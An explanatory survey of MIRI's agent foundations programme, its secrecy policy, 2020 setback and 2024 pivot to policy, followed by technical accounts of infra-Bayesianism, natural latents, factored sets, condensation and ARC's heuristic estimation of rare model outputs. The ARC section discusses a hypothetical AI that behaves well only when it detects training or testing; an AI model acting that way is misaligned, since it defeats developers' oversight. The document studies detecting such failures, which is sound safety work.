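In the same November 2018 update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI had been moving toward this policy since early 2017. The policy covered its research in general, including agent foundations, although some theoretical writing continued to appear in public.

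One reason was the danger of helping people build advanced AI faster. Soares thought a theory of alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for every result. Interval arithmetic shows how large the errors can be but does not make computers faster, so a theory like it would be safe to publish. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which cannot classify a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of insight they had found, and that it could take years to see where the insight led.

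Soares also thought secrecy would help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much. Most scientists could sensibly skip Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations, and Soares expected the same of MIRI's work. He called the purpose of that work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

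Soares listed the drawbacks himself. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less criticism from elsewhere, and would give donors less to judge it by. Other researchers would lose the benefit of its insights. MIRI planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers, but he expected the remaining drawbacks to take full effect.

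His case for secrecy relied partly on the fact that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory anyway. That made the policy seem to do little harm, but secrecy also removed one of the few ways their interest might have grown. In the same document he said he had solved the original version of the tiling problem, a central problem in the agenda about when an agent can approve a successor like itself. He said a paper would be out "eventually", and that he no longer put much time into writing papers. Outsiders interested in the problem therefore knew that MIRI believed it had an answer, but could not examine it.

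### What "largely failed" in 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that a project had "largely failed", meaning the private research begun in 2017 and in particular the attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent. The summary in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, explicitly applies the phrase to the "new research directions" of 2017. People often misread it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. A MIRI employee corrected this mistake in an online discussion, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the newer work, not the projects linked to agent foundations.

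The mistake is easy to make because the 2017 work counts as agent foundations in the broad sense, and Soares had called it closely continuous with the older agenda. But work on the older problems was still producing results that MIRI liked. The public work it found most interesting in 2020 was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and the infra-Bayesian theory of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Garrabrant and Abram Demski also expanded their series on embedded agency.

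Soares used "failure" to mean that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. They stopped partly because he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should switch projects if the current one was moving too slowly to meet it. Nobody outside MIRI could help decide among his three explanations because MIRI kept the work private.

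Lack of money did not force the decision. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, including the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic, and felt financially secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. Some of the staff on the 2017 projects left, some tried to rescue the projects, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about anyone else's approach to alignment. For the next two years they looked for a better plan while supporting, on a smaller scale, agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 work.

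### Policy before research

MIRI did not find a research plan it believed in. In January 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had made the change during 2023, and Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. MIRI wrote in its next newsletter that its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

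The pessimism came partly from OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023), which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. The models made it seem more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how many years away they expected AGI to be. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. The majority answered less than ten, but one answer of 52 years pulled up the mean. The median corresponds to about 2032, whereas in 2017 the staff had thought there was a good chance that AGI would still not exist in 2035.

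The hope came from the public's reaction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

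Soares and Yudkowsky also gave research a lower priority because they believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance their own minds first, for example by "uploading" (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, even a long halt in AI development would not make the existing agenda urgent. Others at MIRI were hopeful about enhancement to varying degrees.

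The announcement included a dissent from someone at MIRI, who agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted to hire more people for experimental work and thought MIRI could use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that supported safety standards. The dissenter also expected technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies to achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

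### The team leaves

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes its communications strategy as explaining to policymakers and the public why they urgently needed to shut down frontier AI development. The agent foundations team, which included Demski and Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024.

MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team and changing what it worked on. They had also considered making it an independent group with its own restricted funds, as the forecasting organization AI Impacts had. MIRI would have been the group's fiscal sponsor, providing a legal home and handling donations. The leaders decided instead that parting ways made the most sense.

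The decision puzzled some supporters. One pointed out that a pause in AI development helps only if people use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems it thought someone had to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although the employee thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI remained open to sponsoring other alignment work. The reply suggests that the leaders doubted this line of research in particular, and not only whether enough time remained for research of any kind.

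That August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The discussions that led to the team's removal, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments. Readers urged him to offer larger subscriptions, because he would have needed hundreds of people at the highest existing level to earn a salary.

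People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue much the same research, and he intended to, with trust between successive agents as his main subject. But years of secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the team made a good enough discovery, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought secret research progressed more slowly because it got so little feedback, the opposite of what Soares had predicted in 2018. So he planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. A year later he and two co-authors released "Understanding Trust", their paper on tiling agents.

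### No new home

One organizer who tried to help the team first drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision. After talking to the researchers, the organizer concluded that they would be better off with their own institution, where they could raise money and set their agenda without depending on leaders who had lost hope in the work. The researchers had not settled on a leader or a common programme, so the most realistic short-term option was an umbrella organization that would host individual researchers.

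This became AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. On behalf of several former MIRI researchers, it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder of work on humanity's long-term survival, but received relatively little. Its founders kept looking for a better model, while the researchers mostly had to apply for grants separately. The team had lost its salaries, shared employer and administrative support, and AFFINE was too small to replace them.

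MIRI itself remained well funded. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and the same Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves even if it raised nothing, and to spend about $8 million in 2026. By then its two main teams worked on communications and governance. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI planned to hire for both teams in 2026 and still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

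In a discussion of the fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI talk about agency. This praise and the size of MIRI's reserves make it unlikely that MIRI let the team go because it thought the team's past work was worthless or could not afford to keep it.

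## The learning-theoretic agenda and natural latents

By the time MIRI let its team go, two programmes based elsewhere had taken up parts of the 2014 agenda. Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician who had extended logical induction in 2017, studies agents that must learn about a world too complex for them to model. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds can translate between their different internal concepts. Former members of MIRI's team have also worked on concepts and causes.

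### Regret in a world too complex to model

With her learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy wants to develop a mathematical theory that covers both people and the AI systems they want, and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. She takes her standard of success from learning theory, the study of what a system can learn from experience and how fast.

That standard is regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns and the reward it could have expected if it had known the relevant facts from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 70 percent of plays and another on 30 percent. A player who tries the worse machine 100 times before settling on the better one has an expected regret of 100 × $0.40 = $40. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some function of the number of rounds, *T*. If the bound grows like √*T*, it only doubles when the agent plays four times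 as long, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Most regret bounds, like AIXI's guarantees, assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent cannot meet this assumption. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, introduced Kosoy's theory as an answer to two problems. The true environment may be one the agent cannot consider, and it may simulate the agent and respond to the result, as in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy was therefore working on embedded world-models and decision theory together.

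She and Alexander Appel introduced her solution, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. It drops the assumption that a hypothesis must give a probability for everything. A self-driving car, for example, can predict much of the traffic from physics and common habits, but not the quirks of each driver. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the predictable part and leave the rest open. One of the hypotheses still has to be true, but this requirement is much easier to meet when hypotheses can be incomplete.

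### The Ellsberg urn

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set also contains every weighted average of its members. The agent values an action by its worst case, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set Ψ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows the difference from ordinary probability. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Let *B* be the number of black balls. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

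| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30/90 | Any *B* | $33.33 |
| Black | *B*/90 | *B* = 0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | (90 − *B*)/90 | *B* = 60 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 60/90 | Any *B* | $66.67 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black justifies both choices, since the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Both choices follow from the worst-case rule.

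Sets of probabilities are an old idea in statistics and philosophy, but it is hard to say how an agent should update them. Suppose the agent has bet on "black or yellow", learns that the ball is not yellow, and may now switch from black to red. If it applies Bayes's rule to every distribution in the set, the chance of red becomes 30/(30 + *B*), at worst one third, and the chance of black becomes *B*/(30 + *B*), at worst zero. The agent therefore switches to red, although before the draw it preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

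With infra-Bayesian updating, the agent avoids the reversal because it still counts what it stood to win in the cases it has now ruled out. Under each distribution, yellow would have contributed $100 × (60 − *B*)/90 to the bet's expected value. The agent keeps this amount as a constant and does not scale up the remaining probabilities separately for each distribution. Staying with black is then worth $100 × *B*/90 plus the constant, or $66.67 for every *B*. Switching to red is worth $33.33 plus the constant, which is zero if *B* is 60, so red could be worth as little as $33.33. The agent therefore stays with black, as it had planned. Updateless decision theory also aims to have agents keep to their original plans.

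### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) measured regret against the best reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis *M*:

$$\max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)]$$

*M*(*a*) is the set of distributions over outcomes *o* that the hypothesis allows after action *a*, and *r* is the reward. In each round the environment may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on the agent's earlier behaviour. Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds do not match, but they determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than *T* raised to some power less than 1. Their learner predicts with a simulated prediction market, the device Kosoy had adapted from logical induction.

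One result bounds the regret of an agent that acts for *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in a world with *S* states and *A* actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Appel and Kosoy reduced the best earlier bound from $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$ to $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. When *T* is a million, the factor that depends on *T* is 10,000 in the old bound and 1,000 in the new one. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. Their algorithm may also take impractically long to run.

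Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, who works at her research group, CORAL, then looked for an efficient learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) considers hypotheses that are linear equations connecting the agent's action to the average outcome. For example, a shopkeeper might know that the total sales of two products depend linearly on the price, without knowing the equation or how customers will divide their purchases between the products on any day.

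The simplest version of their learner repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps a region of action–outcome pairs that it considers possible, and enlarges the region when an average falls outside it. For the next block, it chooses the action with the best worst case inside the region. The learner may never discover some outcomes that the true equation allows, but the environment never produces those outcomes, so missing them does not hurt its performance. This version has regret of about *T*^(2/3). A refined version achieves about √*T*, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time.

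Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so they have no efficient solution if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Another obstacle is that even simple hypotheses stating only an inequality, such as a minimum expected reward, often have poor regret bounds, as Kosoy had reported in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

A group of 15 people in a mentorship programme called SPAR, most of them new to the theory, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice of two slot machines. In "risky" worlds, the machine that usually gave the better reward sometimes deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the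 ordinary Bayesian agents started with a fixed estimate of that probability.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Rate of catastrophes | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a badly mistaken Bayesian agent but no better than a well-informed one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. Aryal and colleagues also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. The agent correctly took one box when the predictor was right more than 55 percent of the time, but this test involved no learning because the programmers had given the agent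 the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

The obvious objection to choosing by the worst case is that it is too pessimistic. In another of these experiments, the agent knew only that one slot machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second between 0.4 and 0.8. It always chose the second, and would have done so even if the first had paid better a thousand times in a row. Appel and Kosoy answer that several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. For example, if other drivers always give way at a certain junction, the hypothesis that they do is also true, and the agent can learn to rely on it. This works only if the agent's hypotheses include the favourable pattern, which the slot-machine agent's did not.

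A more serious limitation for alignment is that these regret bounds apply only where the agent can recover from mistakes, as with a slot machine that offers the same choice in every round or a task that restarts after each episode. An agent cannot learn by trial which of its actions are irreversible. It is also unclear whether trained neural networks resemble infra-Bayesian agents. The SPAR experiments cannot test this, because they used hand-built agents with a few hypotheses supplied in advance. Kosoy expects real agents to approximate the ideal at best, but thinks the theory will still help people understand them.

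Arb Research named Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szücs in its 2025 entry on the programme. Pathak and the SPAR group have joined them. The SPAR group is the largest set of newcomers so far, but one short project is not enough to tell whether its members will stay.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell worked on a different part of the 2014 problem of world-models. The designers of the diamond-making agent need some assurance that their concept of diamond has a counterpart in the agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell asked only about beliefs, setting aside choice, self-reference and logical uncertainty. They also dropped the assumption that the designers know the form of the agent's model.

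In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) considered two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may explain these observations with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
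- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Anyone can estimate it from a small region of the gas, and once it is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

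Suppose Alice's latent variable and Bob's both satisfy mediation. By the main theorem, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, each observation determines it, so it is information that the two observations share. Bob's variable contains all such information because it mediates between the observations, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is a function of Bob's whichever one he uses. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument it must be a function of *X*₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

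Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem also covers approximate ones. Wentworth and Lorell gave the example of Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because she can nearly always infer either batch's median from the other batch.

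The remaining uncertainty about the first median, given the second batch, averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Almost all of it comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so roughly 6 percent of the possible biases leave the median substantially uncertain. By the theorem, the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well below this bound.

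The median is not a natural latent. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, the coin could be slightly or heavily biased, so she can still learn something about one batch from the other. The bias comes much closer to being one, since each batch gives almost the same estimate of it.

The main weakness of the theory is that nothing guarantees a natural latent for the concepts that matter. Temperature has one, but human welfare might not. If it does not, the theorem rules out any guarantee of translation unless one can assume more about the other mind. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that both reasoners make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts, while a highly capable AI system would probably predict many things better than people do. They reply that the reasoners need to agree only about those two parts. Even then, someone would still have to find the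 translation that the theorem shows to exist.

*Natural Latents* reports no experiments. It cites other research in which neural networks developed concepts that people can recognize, and separately trained networks developed similar internal representations. These findings make it more plausible that different minds converge on the same concepts, but they support the theory only indirectly, because a shared concept need not satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions. A direct test would look for variables that meet both conditions in two trained networks and check whether each can be computed from the other.

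Arb Research lists Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese, Sam Eisenstat and Fernando Rosas under "natural abstractions", its heading for this line of work. It also lists work on similarities between networks by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who reached their hypothesis through machine learning experiments rather than agent foundations.

### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant approached concepts through causation. Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which functional decision theory relies on, start with a given list of variables, but an embedded agent has to choose its own. Garrabrant dropped the given list in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which he wrote while still at MIRI.

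He starts with a finite set of possible worlds. A factorization is a set of questions about the worlds, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

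Suppose a sender transmits a bit *X*, which is 1 in 60 percent of cases, and noise flips it 10 percent of the time. The receiver reads *Y*. Let *Z* record whether *X* and *Y* differ. Someone with a long table of *X* and *Y* can check how often they differ without knowing which came first. The rate is 10 percent whatever *X* is, so *Z* is independent of *X*. But *Z* depends on *Y*, because the rate is about 7 percent when *Y* is 1 and 14 percent when *Y* is 0.

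The independence of *X* and *Z* suggests that their histories do not overlap. *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, so every factor in *X*'s history must be in the history of *Y* or *Z*. None is in *Z*'s history, so they are all in *Y*'s. The same argument applies to *Z*, so *X* and *Z* both come before *Y*. A causal graph of *X* and *Y* alone could not show this order, because an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well.

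The inference assumes that independence in the data is not a coincidence. If the sender transmitted 1 exactly half the time, *Z* would be independent of *Y* as well, and the argument would imply that each bit comes before the other. Pearl's methods for inferring causes make a similar assumption. Exact coincidences are unlikely if nature's probabilities are arbitrary, but they are common in designed systems, where engineers often balance probabilities on purpose.

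*Factored Space Models* (2024), by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others, develops the idea further to deal with variables that are exact functions of other variables. Suppose people choose their coats by the temperature, and a table records it in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Given either reading, the other provides no further information about the coat. No causal graph can represent both facts without also implying that the coat has nothing to do with the temperature. A factored space can represent both because the two readings have the same history. Large-scale properties, such as the position of an object in a picture, are often exact functions of small-scale ones, so the framework can describe causes at both levels. The framework has so far spread mainly through Garrabrant's collaborators.

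### Condensation

Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, asked how a mind should organize what it knows. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains Eisenstat's theory by comparing it with data compression, which makes a file as short as possible but usually leaves it unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Eisenstat instead aims to store information so that people can answer questions while retrieving as little of it as possible.

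Demski imagines an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

Suppose answering one question takes 100 pages on fluid mechanics and answering another takes 80 pages on population dynamics, with 40 pages on differential equations common to both. With one notebook per question, a visitor who asks both needs 180 pages. If the shared pages have their own notebook, that visitor needs only 60 + 40 + 40 = 140, and visitors who ask one question need no more than before. The arrangement that uses the fewest pages therefore separates out what different questions have in common, though this saves nothing if every visitor asks only one question.

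In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their length is measured in bits. The total length of the notebooks needed to answer a set of questions can never be less than the total information in the answers. Eisenstat calls an arrangement that reaches this minimum a perfect condensation. He proved that any two arrangements close to the minimum have approximately equivalent latent variables, so two people who organize the same information well can translate between their concepts.

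This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but a natural latent captures only information that appears in many places, while a condensation also includes what is particular to each question. For a series of coin flips, a condensation has a variable for the coin's bias, which helps with every question, and further variables for the individual flips. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski emphasized the further advantage that a typical question can be answered from a small part of what is stored.

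The theorem assumes that the information can be organized almost perfectly, which may not be true of real knowledge. It also assumes a fixed list of questions. When the information can be organized that well, it does not matter how often people ask each question, but two minds interested in different questions could still form different concepts. The theory also ignores the work needed to use information after retrieving it, so a concept that is easy to retrieve could be impossible to use in practice. Demski called condensation the first progress he had seen towards a general theory of how to structure data, and wrote his account to make it better known. Another writer has since posted a summary of the theory and its relation to natural latents, a much smaller commitment than extending it.

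## Heuristic arguments and theorems about world models

Condensation and natural latents describe how an ideal reasoner might organize what it knows, but nobody has shown that trained neural networks work this way. Two other lines of theory are about trained systems. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that developed heuristic estimation, try to calculate what a network will do from its internal structure, including behavior too rare for tests to reveal. At Google DeepMind, Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent with certain abilities must contain a model of its world, however it was designed or trained.

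### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity they cannot calculate by treating its parts as independent until they find a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this with twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near *N* has about a 1/ln *N* chance of being prime, or 11 percent near 10,000. If whether *x* is prime is independent of whether *x* + 2 is, both are prime about 1.2 percent of the time, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this reasoning makes it look almost certain.

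Such an estimate is always open to revision. The same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but this prediction fails once we account for the fact that one number in each pair is even. The known corrections for twin primes are much smaller. For example, if *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

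Christiano and colleagues proposed logic circuits as a simple setting for studying this kind of reasoning. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If each input is 1 half the time, the presumption of independence gives ½ × ½ = ¼ for the output. If someone then traces the wiring and finds that both inputs come from the same wire, the inputs are always equal, so the estimate rises to ½. If the output requires ten such inputs to be 1, the first estimate is 1/1,024, and finding that two of them are always equal doubles it to 1/512.

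Ignoring connections between gates can produce large errors even in tiny circuits. In one example with three inputs, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47 percent, but the true figure is 25 percent because two of the gates share an input.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure for making and revising these estimates, which they called a heuristic estimator. A program that checks proofs accepts a proof, accepts a disproof or gives no verdict. A heuristic estimator always gives a best guess, written

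$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n),$$

where *X* is the quantity and each π is an argument about it. In the example of the AND gate, the estimate is ¼ with no argument about the wiring and ½ with one.

They listed six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate for a known constant should be that constant, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. When no argument connects two quantities, it should estimate their product by multiplying its estimates for each. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

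It is difficult to decide what a heuristic estimator should assume about covariances that nobody has calculated. Suppose five quantities each have a variance of 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours in the list. The task is to estimate the variance of the first minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth, plus the fifth. Treating every unknown covariance as zero gives 5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. A better assumption is that the covariance shrinks with distance in the list, from 0.9 to 0.81 and so on, which gives about 1. Christiano and colleagues could fill in the missing covariances efficiently in special cases like this one, but not in general.

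ARC researchers later proposed a further standard in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is too low, the estimate should already be higher. They formalized this principle in two ways, but found barriers to building an accurate estimator for two estimation problems.

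### Estimating failures that tests miss

Developers learn what a network does mainly by running it on examples. If it fails on one input in a billion, it will probably pass a million tests in a row. Such a failure can still matter, because a widely used system may process billions of inputs, and an attacker may search for the ones that make it fail.

A heuristic argument can estimate the probability of a failure without anyone finding an example of it. SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces all zeros, but the presumption of independence gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a random input will do so. An estimator that could analyse a neural network in the same way might detect a harmful response even if nobody could find the input that triggers it.

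The hardest case is a system that looks for signs that it is being trained or tested and behaves well only then. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggested defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the system might meet in use. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action under that distribution and train the system to lower the estimate. They would need a very strict definition of catastrophe, since a harmless system given enough strange inputs might accidentally do something that looks bad.

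Christiano and colleagues also hoped to learn why a network makes a prediction. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because it predicts that one will be in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. The camera prediction is the same in both cases, so only an account of how the network reached it would distinguish them.

### Tests on small language models

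Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three language models, with one, two and four layers respectively. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token first. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled fragments of Python code, and chose up to 256 target tokens for each. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

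Their main heuristic method uses the list of numbers inside the model just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each run's list into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. The 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial cases this way. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

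Two other methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then correct their estimates for having searched. One chooses each token of the input separately. The other changes a whole input one token at a time, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average scores were:

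| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, tokens chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The method based on independence clearly beat guessing but lost to both kinds of search, and it did worse on the deeper models. More samples improved it only up to a point, which indicates that the independence assumption was causing errors. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop methods of this kind, because training a model against the results of a search is essentially what adversarial training already does, and that offers little protection against a trigger the search cannot find. Their experiment did not include such a trigger, so it did not test the main advantage they claimed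 for heuristic estimates. It also covered only single tokens, whereas a dangerous plan would involve a long series of outputs.

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins University took up the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They pointed out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and found that the method based on independence tends to overestimate the rarest events. They also objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

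Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous steps have happened. The method estimates each step's probability by sampling possible internal states of the model. When high and low guesses were penalized roughly equally, it beat the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When low guesses were penalized much more, the independence method could do better because it mostly guessed too high. Parulekar and Liu adopted ARC's problem but replaced the presumption of independence with sampling, much as outside researchers took up the shutdown problem without MIRI's proposed solution.

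### Estimates without any samples

ARC obtained a stronger result by choosing an easier kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple, untrained layered networks with random weights. Given the weights of one such network, their algorithm estimates its average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

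The algorithm starts with the averages and covariances of the inputs and, optionally, relations among three or more values at a time. It calculates how each layer changes these statistics until it reaches the output. It treats any relations it does not track as zero, which is a form of the presumption of independence. Tracking more relations takes longer but reduces the error.

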